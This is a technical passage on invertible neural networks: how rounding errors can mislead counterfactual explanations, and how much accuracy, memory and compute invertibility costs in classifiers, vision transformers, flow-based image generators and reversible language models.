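A plausible image with the wrong content is more dangerous than an image full of invalid pixels, because it is harder to recognise as a failure. Suppose an image consists of an object l and a background b, the classifier uses only l, and the network stores the background as b · e⁻²⁰ + 1. For l = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the computed features are (0.3, 1) after rounding. To change the classifier's answer, we raise the first feature to 0.7 and run the network backwards, which gives l = 0.7 and b = 0. A viewer would conclude that the background matters to the classifier, although it changed only because of the rounding error.

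Running the classifier forwards on this counterfactual doesn't reveal the error, because the network compresses the background so strongly that the difference doesn't show up in the logit, which is exactly as planned. Inverting the original, unedited features does reveal it, since the background comes back as 0 instead of 0.8. But Glow's results show that an inverse can be accurate on familiar images and fail on others, so the check should also cover the edited features. One way is to change them by about the size of a rounding error and invert them again. In the example, the smallest possible increase in the second feature moves the background by 58. If the picture changes visibly, the counterfactual isn't a reliable explanation.

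## How much accuracy and computing does invertibility cost?

To measure how many photographs a classifier will get wrong because it is invertible, one has to train an invertible network and an ordinary one on the same images, since the number can't be calculated from the limits on discs and rings. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues compared their two i-RevNets on ImageNet with ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and with a RevNet, which has reversible blocks but loses information between some of them.

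| Network | Runs back to the image? | Layers | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 50 | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 56 | 28 million | 25.2% |
| Injective i-RevNet | Yes | 56 | 181 million | 24.7% |
| Bijective i-RevNet | Yes | 300 | 29 million | 26.7% |

With about the same number of parameters, the bijective network's error was 2 points higher than ResNet-50's and 1.5 points higher than the RevNet's. The RevNet is the closer match because it uses the same kind of reversible block, but it keeps max-pooling and strides. The bijective network also has more than five times as many layers, so the 1.5-point difference reflects a whole redesign. The RevNet's reversible blocks added at most 0.5 points to the error compared with ResNet-50. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each error rate has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.5 points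 could be partly chance, but a difference of 2 points is too large to be explained by chance.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the bijective network's narrow early layers. ResNet-50's first layer turns the image into 64 channels of 112 × 112 values, or about 803,000, which is five times as many as the image contains. Its last block outputs only about 100,000. A bijective network must keep the number of values constant, so it has to start with 12 channels at 112 × 112.

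The injective i-RevNet matched ResNet-50's accuracy exactly, but it needed 181 million parameters, seven times as many. It pads the image with zeros, which makes its layers wider. A convolution has separate weights for every pair of input and output channels, so doubling both quadruples the weights. An ordinary network with 181 million parameters might have been more accurate than ResNet-50, so the result doesn't show that injectivity leaves accuracy unaffected.

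The bijective network's gap may be partly due to a lack of tuning. Jacobsen and colleagues tried few training settings and expected further engineering to reduce the gap. The network's training loss fell about as fast as ResNet-50's, which suggests that the constraint did not make training harder. Two years later, Mackowiak and colleagues trained an invertible network only to classify, and it came within 1.13 points of ResNet-50. Other designs did worse. The fully invertible RevNet that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues used to exchange nuisance variables had an ImageNet error of 29.5%.

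### Smaller images

On handwritten digits, Song and colleagues found that MintNet and a ResNet with a similar architecture were both 99.6% accurate. On CIFAR-10, MintNet reached 91.2% and the ResNet 92.6%, a gap of 1.4 points, which means MintNet made 19% more errors. The coupling network of Ardizzone and colleagues had a gap of 2.2 points on the same dataset, or 34% more errors. Both increases are larger than the bijective i-RevNet's 8% on ImageNet.

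Behrmann and colleagues report that their i-ResNets classified digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) about as well as ordinary ResNets, and they call the effect of the Lipschitz limit negligible. An i-ResNet keeps the layers of an ordinary ResNet and only scales down their weights, so it stays closer to a proven design than a coupling network does. Behrmann and colleagues also warn that the special layers that help coupling networks model images can severely hurt classification.

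These classifiers all date from 2018 to 2020. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a fully invertible image classifier with a matched ordinary one, so it is unclear whether a modern design would close the gap.

### Transformers with reversible blocks

In *Reversible Vision Transformers*, Mangalam, Fan and colleagues (2023) made the image transformers ViT and MViT reversible. Each block consists of two additive coupling steps between two streams of features. Attention computes the shift in the first step, and a small network computes it in the second. The equal-width rule prevents a convolutional network from having wide early layers, but it doesn't restrict ViT, which already has the same number of features in every layer.

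| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reversible | Training memory per image, ordinary | Training memory per image, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 79.9% | 66.5 MB | 8.8 MB |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 129.7 MB | 17.0 MB |
| ViT-L | 81.5% | 81.4% | 349.3 MB | 22.6 MB |
| MViT-B | 82.8% | 82.5% | 153.6 MB | 66.8 MB |

The reversible ViTs closely match the ordinary ones, with the same number of parameters and operations, but achieving this took some work. A direct conversion of ViT-B reached only 12.1% accuracy because training became unstable. Removing some of the connections inside the blocks raised this to 77.2%, and changes to the training procedure, such as distorting the training images less, added the remaining 4.6 points. Without the training changes, reversibility would have seemed to lower accuracy by 4.6 points. The i-RevNet was barely tuned, so its 2-point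 gap may likewise overstate how much invertibility reduces accuracy.

However, only the blocks of these transformers are reversible, so one can't run the whole network back to the pixels, as explanations require. The first layer of ViT-S turns each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which has 768 colour values, into 384 numbers, so it loses information before the first reversible block. ViT-B and ViT-L produce 768 and 1,024 numbers per patch, which is enough to keep everything, but they then copy the result into both streams. After an edit to the final features, running the blocks backwards will usually give two different streams, and no image produces such a pair. MViT also has several layers that change the resolution and have no inverse. The near-perfect tie therefore shows that reversible blocks reduce accuracy very little, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a fully bijective network would lose.

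Ordinary image classifiers trained on much more data are far more accurate than all the models in the table. They differ from these models in too many ways for the gap to show how much reversibility reduces accuracy.

### Memory and running time

Reversible blocks save memory during training because they can recompute each layer's input, which an ordinary network has to store. Training uses this input twice, first to compute the layer's output and later to adjust its weights. For example, if a layer computes y = wx, the slope of y with respect to the weight w is x. The computer therefore needs x again to adjust w after it has run the whole network and compared the answer with the label.

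The table above fits this explanation. ViT-L has 24 layers, so it stores about 14.6 MB per layer for each image. The reversible version needs 22.6 MB in total, about as much as one and a half ordinary layers. For ViT-B, which has 12 layers, the reversible version's total is also about one and a half ordinary layers. On a 16 GB graphics card, Mangalam and colleagues could train ViT-L on 26 images at a time and the reversible version on 341.

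If computing the gradients takes twice as long as running the network forwards, the recomputation makes a training step a third longer, raising it from three units of time to four. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, put the usual overhead at 30% to 50%. But larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, which can more than make up for the extra time. In their tests, a reversible language model with 16 layers processed 21% more text per second than an ordinary one, and a model with 96 layers processed 101% more. However, Mangalam and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 13% for a shallow MViT.

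These memory savings are smaller when compared with an ordinary network that also recomputes activations. A 100-layer network can store every tenth layer's output and recompute the others ten at a time. It then keeps about 20 outputs in memory instead of 100, for roughly the same extra work as a reversible network. Reversible blocks still save more, but a network doesn't need to be invertible to save memory. The saving also applies only to training, because a trained classifier doesn't have to store its activations, whether or not it is reversible.

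A fully invertible network can also need more computing. Jacobsen and colleagues found that i-RevNets took a third longer to train than plain RevNets, which they attribute to the larger number of channels. The network of Mackowiak and colleagues needed about twice the parameters and operations of ResNet-50. When the network also has to model images, the amount of computing depends heavily on the design. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues trained MintNet on two graphics processors for about five days (about 10 processor-days). They report six processors for five days for FFJORD, a continuous-time flow (about 30 processor-days), and eight processors for seven days for Glow (about 56).

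### Image generation

Invertible networks have improved quickly at generating images. *SRC-Flow* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares its flow with earlier flows and with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The comparison uses FID (lower is better) on ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Model | Type | What it generates | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
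| TarFlow | Flow | Pixels | 4.69 |
| iTARFlow | Flow | Pixels | 3.32 |
| STARFlow | Flow | Compressed features | 2.40 |
| SimFlow | Flow | Compressed features | 1.90 |
| SRC-Flow | Flow | Compressed features | 1.65 |
| SiD2 | Diffusion | Pixels | 1.38 |
| RAE | Diffusion | Features of a pretrained encoder | 1.13 |
| REPA-E | Diffusion | Compressed features | 1.12 |

SRC-Flow and RAE are the closest to a matched pair because they use the same pretrained encoder and decoder. The encoder represents each image patch with 768 numbers. When Jiang and colleagues trained a flow on all of them, its FID was 3.58, and making the flow almost twice as wide improved this only to 3.54. They argue that a flow has to map all 768 numbers, including redundant ones, through a single bijection, while a diffusion model can spread the modeling over different noise levels.

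Thirty-two combinations of each patch's 768 numbers account for 99% of the variance, so SRC-Flow uses a compressor trained to reduce each patch to 32 numbers. With this compressor, it reached an FID of 1.65. The gap to RAE's 1.13 is only a rough measure of how much invertibility worsens FID, because SRC-Flow has more parameters than RAE (1.4 billion against 839 million) and trained for fewer passes through the data.

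The compression also removed details that matter for recognising objects. A separate classifier identified 82.6% of the images that the decoder restored from the full features, but only 69.1% of those restored from the compressed ones. An explanation based on this flow could not show the lost details. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders aren't invertible and that the exact density applies to the compressed features, not to the image. The pixel-based flows avoid this limitation, but the best one in the comparison scored 3.32, well behind the pixel-based diffusion model's 1.38.

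The decoder can also limit a flow's score. Gu and colleagues note that STARFlow's FID on these images was close to the best its decoder allowed. On smaller images of 64 × 64 pixels, *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* reports an FID of 1.68 for iTARFlow, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* has since improved on that model. *MIMFlow*, another attempt to improve flows, reports that diffusion models were still ahead on the larger images in June 2026.

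Running a transformer-based flow backwards is also slow. SRC-Flow takes about 33 seconds to generate a single image, though it generates 1.32 images per second in batches of 128. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) trains a separate network to approximate the inverse in one step instead of thousands. It reports an FID of 2.39, about the same as STARFlow's, with a tenth of the parameters. The approximation works well for generating images, but it loses the exactness that distinguishes an INN's counterfactuals from those of an ordinary decoder.

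### Language models

For language models, Gal and colleagues offer a recent matched comparison. In one of their designs, each layer's state p depends on the two states before it:

pₗ₊₁ = pₗ₋₁ + 2h f(pₗ),

where f is an ordinary transformer layer and h a fixed step size. For example, let h be 0.5 and f(p) = p². If two successive states are 1 and 2, the next is 1 + 4 = 5. To go back, we subtract f(2) from 5 and recover the 1. As in a coupling block, f needs no inverse.

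They trained a related design, "leapfrog", and a more general version of this "midpoint" design, in which the next state also includes a weighted share of the current one. Both used the same text and settings as GPT-2, an ordinary language model from 2019. The table shows cross-entropy on new text (lower is better).

| Design | 124 million parameters | 772 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.902 | 2.699 |
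| Midpoint | 2.915 | 2.618 |
| Leapfrog | 2.943 | 2.609 |

Gal and colleagues' description of the reversible models as slightly better is true only at the larger size. At the smaller size, both did slightly worse. The paper reports only one result for each model, so it is too early to conclude that reversibility helps as models grow. The question-answering tests add little, because most scores were close to what guessing would give. On a test with two possible answers, for instance, all six models scored between 51% and 55%.

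They also converted existing models into reversible ones with a small amount of extra training. The accuracy of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 50.4% to 49.0% on a broad test of knowledge. This suggests that a trained model can be made reversible with little loss of accuracy.

A much larger example is the language model in *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), which has about 119 billion parameters and uses 5.9 billion of them for each token. Shravan trained it on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and he says reversibility made this possible. But he reports no benchmark scores, and he did not compare the model with an ordinary version because that version would not have fitted on the machine. His results therefore show that a reversible model of this size can be trained, but not how it compares with the best ordinary language models.

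The recent reversible transformers were built to save memory and the recent flows to generate better images, so none of them was designed for interpretation. In a language model with reversible layers, an edited state usually corresponds to no text, which is also a problem for the injective language models described earlier.

### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Some people expect interpretable models to be less accurate because they are restricted, and the best function in a restricted family can't fit the training data better than the best function in a larger family that contains it. Others reply that many different models often predict about equally well, so at least one of them may also be easy to understand. A restriction can even improve accuracy on new data by preventing a model from fitting accidental details of its training data.

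Two networks of the same size often belong to different families, neither of which contains the other, so the argument from restriction is less decisive than it seems. For example, a bijective i-RevNet with 300 layers isn't a special case of ResNet-50. In the larger GPT-2 experiment, the reversible models fitted their training data better than the ordinary model, with losses of 2.52 and 2.58 against 2.65. Mangalam and colleagues also found that reversible transformers needed less of the image distortion normally used to guard against memorising.

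How much accuracy fully invertible classifiers lose depends on the task. They lost none on handwritten digits, and on the autism brain scans an INN did about as well as an earlier deep network. These results fit the view that invertibility need not reduce accuracy. On photographs, most matched comparisons show a loss of 1 to 2 points, which supports the expectation of a trade-off, although better tuning might reduce the loss.

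But these figures measure the effects of making a network invertible, which doesn't necessarily make it interpretable. Some explanations require more than an inverse. To recognise unusual inputs, for example, a classifier also has to model the images, and the two networks of Mackowiak and colleagues that modelled them reasonably well were 5.7 and 10.1 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50. None of the comparisons includes a classifier trained to give each feature a recognisable meaning, so they don't show how much that kind of interpretability reduces accuracy.
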